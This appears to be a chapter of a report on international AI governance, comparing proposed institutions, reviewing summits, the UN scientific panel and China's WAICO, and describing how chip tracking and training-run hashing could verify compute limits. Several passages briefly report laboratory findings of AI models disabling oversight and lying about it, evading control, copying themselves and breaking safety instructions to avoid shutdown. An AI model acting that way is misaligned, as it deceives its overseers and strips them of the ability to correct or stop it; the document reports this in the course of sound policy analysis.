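The IAEA's history also shows that such powers can take decades to build up. Governments founded the agency in 1957 and adopted its first safeguards document in 1961. The NPT gave it a leading role in 1968, but inspectors got stronger tools for finding undeclared nuclear work only in 1997, after Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them. Its members fund it through compulsory contributions, and its board reserves ten seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for AI would give the United States and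 China permanent influence. This might persuade them to join, but it would also put inspections under the control of the countries that most need them.

Some arms control experts reject the comparison altogether. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued that the danger of nuclear weapons was known from early on, whereas there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential risk from AI. They feared that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from people AI was already harming, such as ethnic minorities.

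Afina and Lewis thought, on technical grounds, that IAEA-style safeguards would not work for AI. Nuclear weapons require rare materials, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI is mostly software, has uses throughout society, and is very hard to contain once developers publish it. Afina and Lewis preferred an international agency like the IPCC, or an expanded role for the International Telecommunication Union, which regularly revises its rules on radio frequencies. For approving individual products, they recommended something like the FDA, the American drug regulator.

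The technical objection is strong for existing AI but weaker for the largest new systems. Afina and Lewis acknowledge that training AI can require heavy investment and powerful supercomputers. Governments can count and inspect supercomputers, so an inspectorate might be able to control who trains the most powerful models, even if it could not control who uses a published one. This distinction will matter less if training becomes much cheaper. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years.

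The lack of evidence is more a political problem than a logical one. Governments created the IAEA twelve years after Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do. Since Afina and Lewis wrote, AI models have disabled oversight and lied about it in laboratory experiments, but nothing comparable to Hiroshima has happened. A government would therefore have to accept intrusive inspections on the basis of theory and small experiments.

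The Carnegie Endowment argues that the NPT's exchange of civilian nuclear technology for restraint on weapons worked because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear material, so countries could not turn to one superpower to avoid the other's conditions. Today, a country that disliked American conditions on AI might turn to China.

### Sharing access to AI

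The proposed Frontier AI Collaborative is meant to create a similar bargain. Governments and aid programmes would fund it, often in partnership with companies, and it would supply AI on fair terms to countries that cannot afford to develop their own. One precedent is Gavi, the international vaccine partnership, which negotiates prices with manufacturers and helps poorer countries pay.

Access to advanced AI could reduce existential risk indirectly by rewarding countries that accept strict rules. Ho and colleagues suggest that the Collaborative could also use its own advanced AI for defence, such as repairing security flaws in power grids, though they call these ideas speculative.

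Vaccines are much safer to hand out than powerful AI. The IAEA's fuel bank is a closer parallel, since it supplies uranium for power stations to countries that accept safeguards. That uranium isn't suitable for a bomb without further enrichment. A general-purpose AI model has no equivalent safe form, because the abilities that make it useful to a biologist may also help someone make a weapon. Giving countries access through a remote server is safer than giving them the model's weights, but it leaves them dependent on the supplier. About 2.6 billion people had no internet connection when the Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2024, so they could not use either.

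### CERN for AI

People who call for a "CERN for AI" often mean quite different laboratories. The German computer scientist Philipp Slusallek wanted an open one that would share data and knowledge freely. LAION, a group that promotes open-source AI, proposed a shared facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips for the United States and its allies. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, hoped that an international institution would make research safer by keeping it in a controlled setting, away from the profit motive. An open laboratory could spread the dangerous knowledge that a closed one would be meant to contain.

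The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues describe would focus on safety and have its own computing power and engineers. Leading companies would agree to let its researchers study their models. A shared laboratory could fund tests and tools that everyone could use but no single firm has much reason to provide.

In a later essay on the idea, Chatham House notes that CERN has 23 member states, each with two delegates and one vote, and that its council normally decides by simple majority. This makes it hard for one country or company to take over. But CERN owns the world's best particle accelerator, while a public AI laboratory would probably not own the world's best models. It would have to ask companies for access, and they would worry about leaks. The laboratory might also draw safety researchers away from the companies building the dangerous systems, where their advice could have the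 most effect.

Money and time are further obstacles. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked for a decade on CERN's largest machine. If it could get the chips, an AI laboratory could grow faster by adding them in batches. Chatham House also notes that much of AI safety is about values and how people use a system, which physicists do not have to consider when looking for a particle. A CERN for AI could still make useful discoveries, but companies would be free to ignore them.

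### MAGIC, an exclusive laboratory

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a joint international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. Member countries would ban everyone else from training models above a compute limit. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ FLOP, to be lowered as training became more efficient. *Taking control* (2023) also recommends MAGIC, and argues that a global cap on computing would let MAGIC's researchers work without being drawn into a race.

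Cloud computing companies would enforce the ban at first, since they already track how much computing their customers use. Later, governments would keep a register of advanced chips and stop exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed outside the agreement or broke its rules. Narrower AI, such as software that reads medical scans, could continue as before.

MAGIC's researchers would begin with systems about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of the time, and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. They would move on slowly to stronger systems if they succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there was little evidence that safer designs would work. They also concede that safer systems would be less capable at first. Such systems would therefore lose to unsafe ones in an open market, which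 is the main reason for giving MAGIC a monopoly.

The laboratory would be among the most secure places on Earth, cut off from the internet and perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its scientists would accept background checks, monitoring of their private lives, and the threat of prison for revealing secrets. All countries could join and share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries such as new medicines. Only a few vetted citizens of member countries could do the most sensitive research, so most members would have to trust the laboratory without seeing what happened inside.

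The historical precedents are not very encouraging. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large secrets can be kept, but spies inside the project gave the Soviet Union the design of the bomb. They also cite the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers could sell substitutes, but a country that wants military superiority may see no substitute for advanced AI. The closest precedent is the Baruch Plan. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal.

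Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside. They imagine the United States and a few other countries first imposing their own bans and then turning them into a treaty. If every capable country complied, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would end the race, but safety would then depend on one institution's judgement about when its systems were ready.

### An Intelsat for AGI

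Forethought, a British research group, suggested that the United States might accept an institution modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up the network with other countries. The United States could have built it alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, particularly in developing countries. It signed interim agreements with Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in 1964. Intelsat launched its first satellite the next year and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

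Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) attributes this speed partly to the small number of negotiators and partly to the decision to leave difficult questions for later. Each country's share of the vote depended on how much it used international telephones. The United States had 60.1% at first and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. Important decisions needed a further 12.5% from other members, though for some of these the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it for good. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

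Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a draft treaty based on this history. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea). China could join later. Taiwan, which makes most of those chips, would not be a founder, because its presence might keep China out.

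The project would pay one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Members would need its permission to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. Countries outside the project that respected the limit could use the project's AI, and would receive a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that ignored the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

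The United States would own 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would own a combined 15%. Countries that followed the rules would receive 10%, and new members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of at least six of the nine founders.

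The requirement for the founders' consent could become the only check on the United States. Companies could own shares but could not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and nobody else received their votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the vote. It would then have a two-thirds majority by itself, but would still need to persuade five other founders.

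Forethought thinks a monopoly on AGI would give the project time to slow down at dangerous moments. Being able to pause for even a few months could be very valuable. But Forethought also wants the project to run training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, which it admits would bring AGI sooner. If China stayed out, its government would face a richer and faster rival, and might take fewer safety precautions to catch up. Race models differ on whether a larger lead makes such a contest safer.

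The Soviet Union set up a rival to Intelsat in 1971, but a second satellite network could not threaten anyone's survival, as a rival AGI project might. Intelsat was also easier to share because the armed forces had their own satellites. Governments would be reluctant to share AGI, which would be useful for intelligence, cyberattacks and weapons research. US allies have more bargaining power over AGI than they had over Intelsat, since the United States relies on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its chips. They could threaten to withhold these supplies, although Forethought accepts that this seems unlikely unless governments come to believe that AGI is close.

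The promise to renegotiate might also be worth less than it was for Intelsat. The United States accepted a smaller share of Intelsat in 1973 partly because everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink. Forethought's proposed interim treaty would last until 2045 or five years after AGI arrives, whichever comes first. By then, a country with effective control of AGI might have no need to compromise.

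### Does a single project concentrate too much power?

Anyone who controlled the world's only AGI project might be able to dominate everyone else. Its member countries could dominate other countries, the United States could dominate its partners, or a few officials could seize control from their own governments. Some critics of central control also think it would protect today's leading companies from competition and make their models a more valuable target for thieves.

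Forethought replies that a coalition is safer than the most likely government alternative, an American project with no foreign partners. Each ally would fear losing its independence and insist on checks. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require the consent of two-thirds. The rules on the AI's values should prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person.

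This is a good reply to supporters of a national project, but a weaker one to people who prefer several regulated private companies. Forethought itself lists the concentration and abuse of power as a disadvantage compared with that option. The technical safeguards are also untested. Someone has to unlock the weights to run the model, and half the data centres would be in the United States, where the government could seize them. The switches would help only if the allies noticed in time and dared to use them.

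Bostrom's 2025 paper *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* argues that private companies could build AGI under government regulation while people and countries around the world bought their shares. This would be more practical than a new international laboratory if AGI were only a few years away, because the companies already exist. Shareholders would gain a claim on the profits, but owning shares in several competing companies would not by itself stop those companies from racing.

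### One central body or many

By March 2024, the Carnegie Endowment believed the search for a single institution had faded. It expected a *regime complex*, a set of overlapping institutions with different members and purposes, none of which has authority over the others. Climate policy already works this way. The IPCC assesses the science, treaties set goals, development banks and special funds provide money, and groups of cities and companies make their own promises.

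Dividing the work among several institutions lets governments start where they agree. Nearly every country could join a scientific panel, while a few close allies work on military questions and companies help write technical standards. Much of this needs no treaty, which helps because the US Senate rarely approves one. If one institution fails, the others can continue.

But no single body is in charge of these institutions, so they may duplicate one another's work or each leave a problem to the others. A government that dislikes one set of rules can look for a more lenient forum or found its own. The Carnegie Endowment cites cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers left its governance badly fragmented.

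How much these gaps matter depends on the danger. A dozen institutions that together prevent most AI-assisted fraud have done a good job. With superintelligence, one uncontrolled project could be enough for a catastrophe, so at least one rule would have to cover every country able to build it. That rule could be a narrow agreement on the largest training runs, which could exist alongside many looser institutions without a world government or a single AI agency. But a regime complex gives no particular reason to expect that anyone will negotiate such an agreement. Forethought's proposals show that the search for a central project resumed after 2024.

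The institutions that could do most to slow a race generally need the most from the United States or China:

| Type | Speed | US and Chinese consent | Intrusiveness | Effect on racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Quick to start, but full assessments take years | Useful but not essential | Low | Indirect, by narrowing disagreement about the danger |
| Emergency response | Fairly quick | Needed for incidents in either country | Low to moderate | Small |
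| Standards body | Slow to agree on rules and update them | Can start without either | Low | Small unless governments enforce the standards |
| Certification of countries | Faster if a small group begins | Both needed to cover the leading developers | Moderate | Reduces the reward for lax civilian rules, but leaves out military AI |
| Inspectorate | Slow if it develops as the IAEA did | Both essential | High | Large if a treaty sets limits to enforce |
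| Access body | Moderate | At least one needed as a supplier | Low to moderate | Can reward restraint, but may spread dangerous abilities |
| CERN for AI | Several years | Can start without either | Low, apart from access to companies' models | Small unless members limit their own projects |
| MAGIC | Slow, because it needs a global ban | Both essential | Very high | Ends the race if every capable country complies |
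| Intelsat for AGI | About two years if it matches Intelsat's interim agreements | US essential, China optional | High for members | Ends racing among members, but may intensify it with outsiders |

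## Summits, scientific panels and the United Nations, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 governments have turned some of these designs into institutions. They have held four summits, commissioned a scientific report, opened testing institutes and created a UN panel, and China has founded its own organisation. None of these can inspect or stop a dangerous AI project, the powers that matter to anyone who fears an existential catastrophe.

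### Four summits

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park, and South Korea, France and India hosted the later ones.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | What it contains on catastrophic risk | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | None among those attending |
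| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the European Union | Severe risks, including AI that evades human oversight | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 signatories | Only praise for the safety work of the earlier summits | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations at first | A general call for secure and robust AI | None among the leading AI powers |

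*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) matters mainly because both the United States and China endorsed it. The signatories attributed the risks to deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control", and worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They did not mention extinction or accept any limit on what they or their companies could build. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, but left each country free to classify risks according to its own circumstances.

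In Seoul, ministers described the danger more precisely, naming AI that could help people make chemical or biological weapons and AI that could deceive its overseers or copy itself without permission. They also planned to propose common thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit. China took part in the meeting but did not sign the ministers' statement.

Sixteen companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, made the most ambitious promise of the summits. Each would set thresholds for intolerable risk and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. As written, the promise would stop a dangerous project, but it has no legal force, and the company that wants to build the model also sets the threshold and judges whether the model has crossed it.

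The governments did not produce their common thresholds in Paris. France had renamed the meeting an "AI Action Summit" and gave more attention to investment, jobs and energy use. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that China, India and the African Union were among the 61 signatories of the Paris declaration. Britain refused to sign because it found the text vague on global governance and weak on national security. The United States did not sign either. Its vice-president, JD Vance, had nearly the opposite concern to Britain's and told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

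The New Delhi summit was the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The United States, Britain and China all endorsed its declaration, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 endorsements. The declaration has seven pillars, including wider access to AI, economic growth and science (Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). It recommends secure AI as "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits", which is an argument for reliable products. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found only voluntary initiatives in the declaration and no concrete commitments.

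The summits gained signatories as they moved away from their original subject, partly because more guests were invited. A declaration that requires nothing of its signatories is also easy to sign, so the American signature in New Delhi is weak evidence that the United States would accept limits.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is probably the most useful result of the Bletchley summit. Governments at the summit asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

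Governments nominate some of the contributors but do not control the text. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN chose an advisory panel for the interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). The report's 75 experts "collectively had full discretion" over the content. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio counts 32 national nominees and 26 senior advisers among the people who helped. He also says the report makes no policy recommendations because its sponsors asked for none.

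Bengio's team can work faster than the IPCC because it does not need governments to approve its wording. It published two short updates in late 2025, between the full editions. The drawback is that no government has to endorse the findings.

The report has had some influence anyway, even in China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion among AI policy specialists in July 2026. Participants observed that the report's main categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law. A shared vocabulary should help future negotiators, though it doesn't settle how likely each danger is.

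### The safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced government institutes for testing advanced AI in November 2023, and other countries followed. The institutes test new models, often before release, for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In November 2024, at a meeting in San Francisco, nine countries and the EU launched an international network of these institutes. China was not a member. The network's members have tested models together, partly to learn whether different teams get the same results and whether safeguards work in languages other than English.

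Both founding institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The testing continues, but the new names suit a technical service better than a future regulator.

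The institutes also need the companies' cooperation. Tanner and colleagues report that CAISI agreed on pre-release testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, after earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June President Trump signed an executive order under which developers may give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or approval. It puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, gives CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role, and does not specify any testing during the 30 days. If CAISI's testers find something alarming, they can tell the company and the rest of the government, but they cannot halt the work.

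### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the panel's rules. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. Every year the members summarise existing research in a report that must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive".

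The panel is not allowed to consider military AI. Another UN General Assembly resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, covers military AI and excludes civilian AI. This division is awkward for general-purpose systems, because an army can use the same model as a software company. It also prevents the panel from examining the military rivalry that drives states to take risks in most of the race models.

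The panel was controversial before it had written anything. In February 2026, the Assembly approved its 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to a state-owned bank. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN’s mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer quotes her as saying that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to influence by authoritarian regimes.

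The panel can only publish reports and has no authority over AI. A government that objects to a UN report is unlikely to admit UN inspectors to its laboratories. The United States might still accept inspection under another arrangement, such as a direct agreement with China, because much of its complaint was about the UN itself and how it had chosen the panel's members.

In its preliminary report that July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel found that people lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It cited laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and leading systems' growing ability to recognise when they are being tested.

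The panel has two American and two Chinese members, and others from Russia, Iran, India and Burkina Faso. This mix makes their broad agreement harder for a government to dismiss as one country's propaganda or one company's marketing. Their agreement is weaker as independent confirmation of the International AI Safety Report, because Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the panel. Members affirmed only broad agreement and did not have to endorse every point.

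The panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models and depend on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt". The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Most governments would have nobody qualified to inspect a laboratory in either country, even if they had the legal right to do so.

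The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such a panel will lose authority if it ignores political realities or lets governments influence its science. The co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose to make no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. That is a sensible way to protect a new institution, but it leaves each government to decide what, if anything, it must do in response to a warning of catastrophe.

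### The dialogue in Geneva

The panel presents its findings to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting that lasts up to two days. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could attend, and the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records delegations from 163. More than 60 ministers came, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

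The meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, and no negotiated commitments. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four points on which the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI could do a great deal for development if countries build the capacity to use it.
- Large gaps in computing power, data and skills still separate countries.
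- Governments must protect human rights, and especially children, from AI-related harm.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Loss of control does not appear among them, although the panel had just presented its warning to the same meeting. In earlier consultations, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The governments' choice makes sense for a country with no AI industry, which could use computers and trained staff immediately but can do little to make an American or Chinese laboratory safer. Still, their ranking suggests that a forum of all countries may not press the United States and China on the risk of extinction, even though every country shares it.

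In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some participants thought the Geneva meeting had given poorer countries their first real chance to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The second dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The co-chairs have the harder task of getting governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The General Assembly can then decide whether to continue the panel and the dialogue when it reviews its wider digital policy in the session that begins in September 2027.

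### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Ten days after the Geneva meeting, Xi Jinping opened an AI conference in Shanghai by announcing a new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which his premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a year earlier. Xi presented it as China's answer to the call of the Global South and predicted that it would be "an important milestone in the history of AI development". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who attended, called it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had launched in 2023. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports both speeches.

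Twenty-nine countries had signed WAICO's founding agreement the day before, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) also counts Brazil as a founder. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members. China became the first to ratify the agreement that month, but the organization was not yet fully operational, as EconoTimes reported in *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

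The founding agreement commits WAICO to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. None of these functions would let WAICO enter a laboratory or limit a training run. Support for open-source AI could make control harder, since developers cannot recall model weights once they are published.

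Participants in the July discussion considered WAICO "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. No Western countries and few African ones had signed. Participants also noted that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than by diplomacy. WAICO may still benefit its members by giving them computing power or training, but without the United States it cannot restrain a race between the two leading developers.

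The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. The Carnegie Endowment feared that rival clubs would form with competing rules. That may be happening, although neither group has many rules so far and Kazakhstan has joined both.

### The Council of Europe convention

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened for signature a binding treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain and the EU signed. The treaty takes effect about three months after its fifth ratification. It was still not in force in March 2026, according to an encyclopaedia article, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

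Its exemptions cover many of the projects that people worried about extinction would most want to control. The text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), excludes national defence. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still comply with international law. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

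Because of that last condition, a lawyer could argue that the treaty applies even before release, since testing an AI nobody can control threatens the right to life. But each country supervises its own compliance and reports to the other parties, who cannot send inspectors. A government running the dangerous project itself could invoke national security.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

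Since 2013, states have also been discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The talks take place under a UN convention on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In November 2026 the members agreed to start drafting rules, but did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States and Russia have resisted a binding agreement.

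Judging by this record, a treaty on superintelligence negotiated in the same kind of forum would probably come too late. Autonomous weapons were in some ways an easier subject, because diplomats could discuss machines that already existed and did not have to agree on whether a future system might kill everyone.

The comparison with autonomous weapons has limits, because a state that builds such a weapon mainly endangers its enemies, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence could destroy the state that built it. Governments that believed this would have much more reason to hurry. They could leave the consensus forum, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in the 1990s. Those countries had a treaty within about a year, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. A treaty on superintelligence without two of those three would not end the race to build it.

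### Where the power to intervene lies

A government can cut off access to an AI model on its own authority, which none of these bodies can do. The United States did this in June 2026, when it blocked foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. According to Tanner and colleagues, many Pax Silica members now want reassurance that they will keep their access to American models. A government can use this power to contain a danger or to gain an advantage over other countries, and those countries may not be able to tell which it is doing.

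The European Union comes closest to having such power internationally. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a powerful general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can order the company to restrict or withdraw it. These powers apply only if the company offers the model in Europe, and the Act exempts military and national security uses. A laboratory that kept a dangerous system for its own research, or built one for its government, could largely avoid these powers.

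Participants in the July discussion expected little of substance from the UN General Assembly unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond when someone misuses a model whose weights are public.

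## How limits on AI development could be verified, 2023 to 2026

A government that promises to limit AI wants to know whether its rivals are keeping the same promise, and in some models of an AI race, whether restraint is worthwhile depends on that knowledge. Since 2023, a small group of researchers has worked out how inspectors might provide it. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), inspectors would need to know where AI chips are, what people use them for and what the resulting systems can do. Governments could already do much of the work of finding chips. Proving what the chips have computed is harder, and most methods for doing so exist only as designs.

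### Why inspectors would count chips

Inspectors could verify limits on AI development by tracking advanced AI chips, which are specialised and expensive. A developer needs thousands of them at once to train a leading model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips as a better target than electricity, which has too many other uses, or data and algorithms, which take up too little space. Code and new training methods are also hard to track, because anyone can copy code in seconds and a new method may exist only in a few people's heads.

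AI chips come from very few companies. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the memory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory onwards or, in the worst case, stop production. They expect that nobody will be able to build a secret factory for such chips in the next few years.

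Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide when they are in use. The usual unit of comparison is the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, as much as several thousand homes, and needs industrial cooling equipment.

Counting chips shows what their owner could train but not whether the result would be dangerous. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that telling benign AI from dangerous AI is one of the hard parts of verifying a treaty. A treaty with badly chosen limits would achieve little even if compliance could be verified perfectly.

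### Registering chips and finding data centres

The first step is a chip register. Owners would tell a central regulator which chips they have and where, and would report every sale, much as people register cars. This would show who is responsible for each chip and would intrude very little. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart estimated that governments could set up a register in less than a year.

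New chips could enter the register at the factory, but millions are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Governments could probably trace many of the others, but Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million might remain unaccounted for. Knowing a chip's owner also does not reveal which building it is in.

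Servers around the world could check a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near that server. This reveals only a rough position, so it is less intrusive than an on-site inspection. Scher and Thiergart thought it would take two to four years to introduce, because existing chips may not be secure enough to stop a determined government from faking the replies.

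Governments can look for undeclared data centres by satellite without anyone's permission. Epoch AI combined satellite images with building permits and company documents, and found sites that held 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, image-recognition software identified every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. They conclude that satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, data centres look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings.

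This limit is uncertain because it rests on one analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. A determined government might also conceal a much larger site. Scher and Thiergart therefore preferred to track chips from the factory and treated the search for secret buildings as a backup.

### Inspecting a data centre

Inspectors could visit declared sites, check a random sample of chips against the register, and install cameras to check that none left between visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use but labour-intensive. It is also much more intrusive than a register or satellite monitoring, because it brings foreigners into buildings that hold a company's or an army's most valuable secrets. Under arms treaties that began in the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent by each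 stationing inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants.

Inspectors who visit a site can confirm that the chips are there, but not what they have been used for. That is enough if an agreement requires the owner to switch them off, because inspectors can see that the chips have no power. A complete halt is therefore easier to verify than a limit that allows some uses and forbids others, which requires inspectors to find out what each large group of chips has computed.

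### Shavit's scheme for checking training runs

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed the first detailed way to verify limits on AI development. During training, a model's weights are spread across many chips and change at every step. Under this scheme, each chip's built-in software would copy its share of the weights at random moments, perhaps once every ten days on average, and compute a *hash* of the copy, a short code that works like a fingerprint. The developer would keep the weights, and inspectors would see only the hash.

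The developer would also keep a *training transcript*, a record of the data and settings it used, with full copies of the weights from different stages of the run. When inspectors found a hash of weights on a chip, the developer would have to produce a transcript that led to exactly those weights. An accurate transcript would show how much computing power and what data the run had used, and how well the finished model performed on tests.

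Repeating the whole run to check the transcript would take as much computing power as the original, so inspectors would repeat only a few segments chosen at random. For each, they would start from one saved copy of the weights and train up to the next. A result close to the developer's copy would suggest that the transcript was genuine. Inspectors would do this in a *trusted cluster*, a small data centre that both sides had secured and cut off from the outside world. They would learn whether the transcript had passed the check, but would not see the data or the model.

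Inspectors could check just a sample of chips, because one incriminating hash is enough to expose a run. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly trains a model using about 10²⁵ FLOP. Shavit calculates that inspectors who checked 771 of its chips a year would have a 90% chance of discovering the run within 30 days of its end. To catch a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which used about a thirtieth as much computing, inspectors would have to check about 24,300 chips a year.

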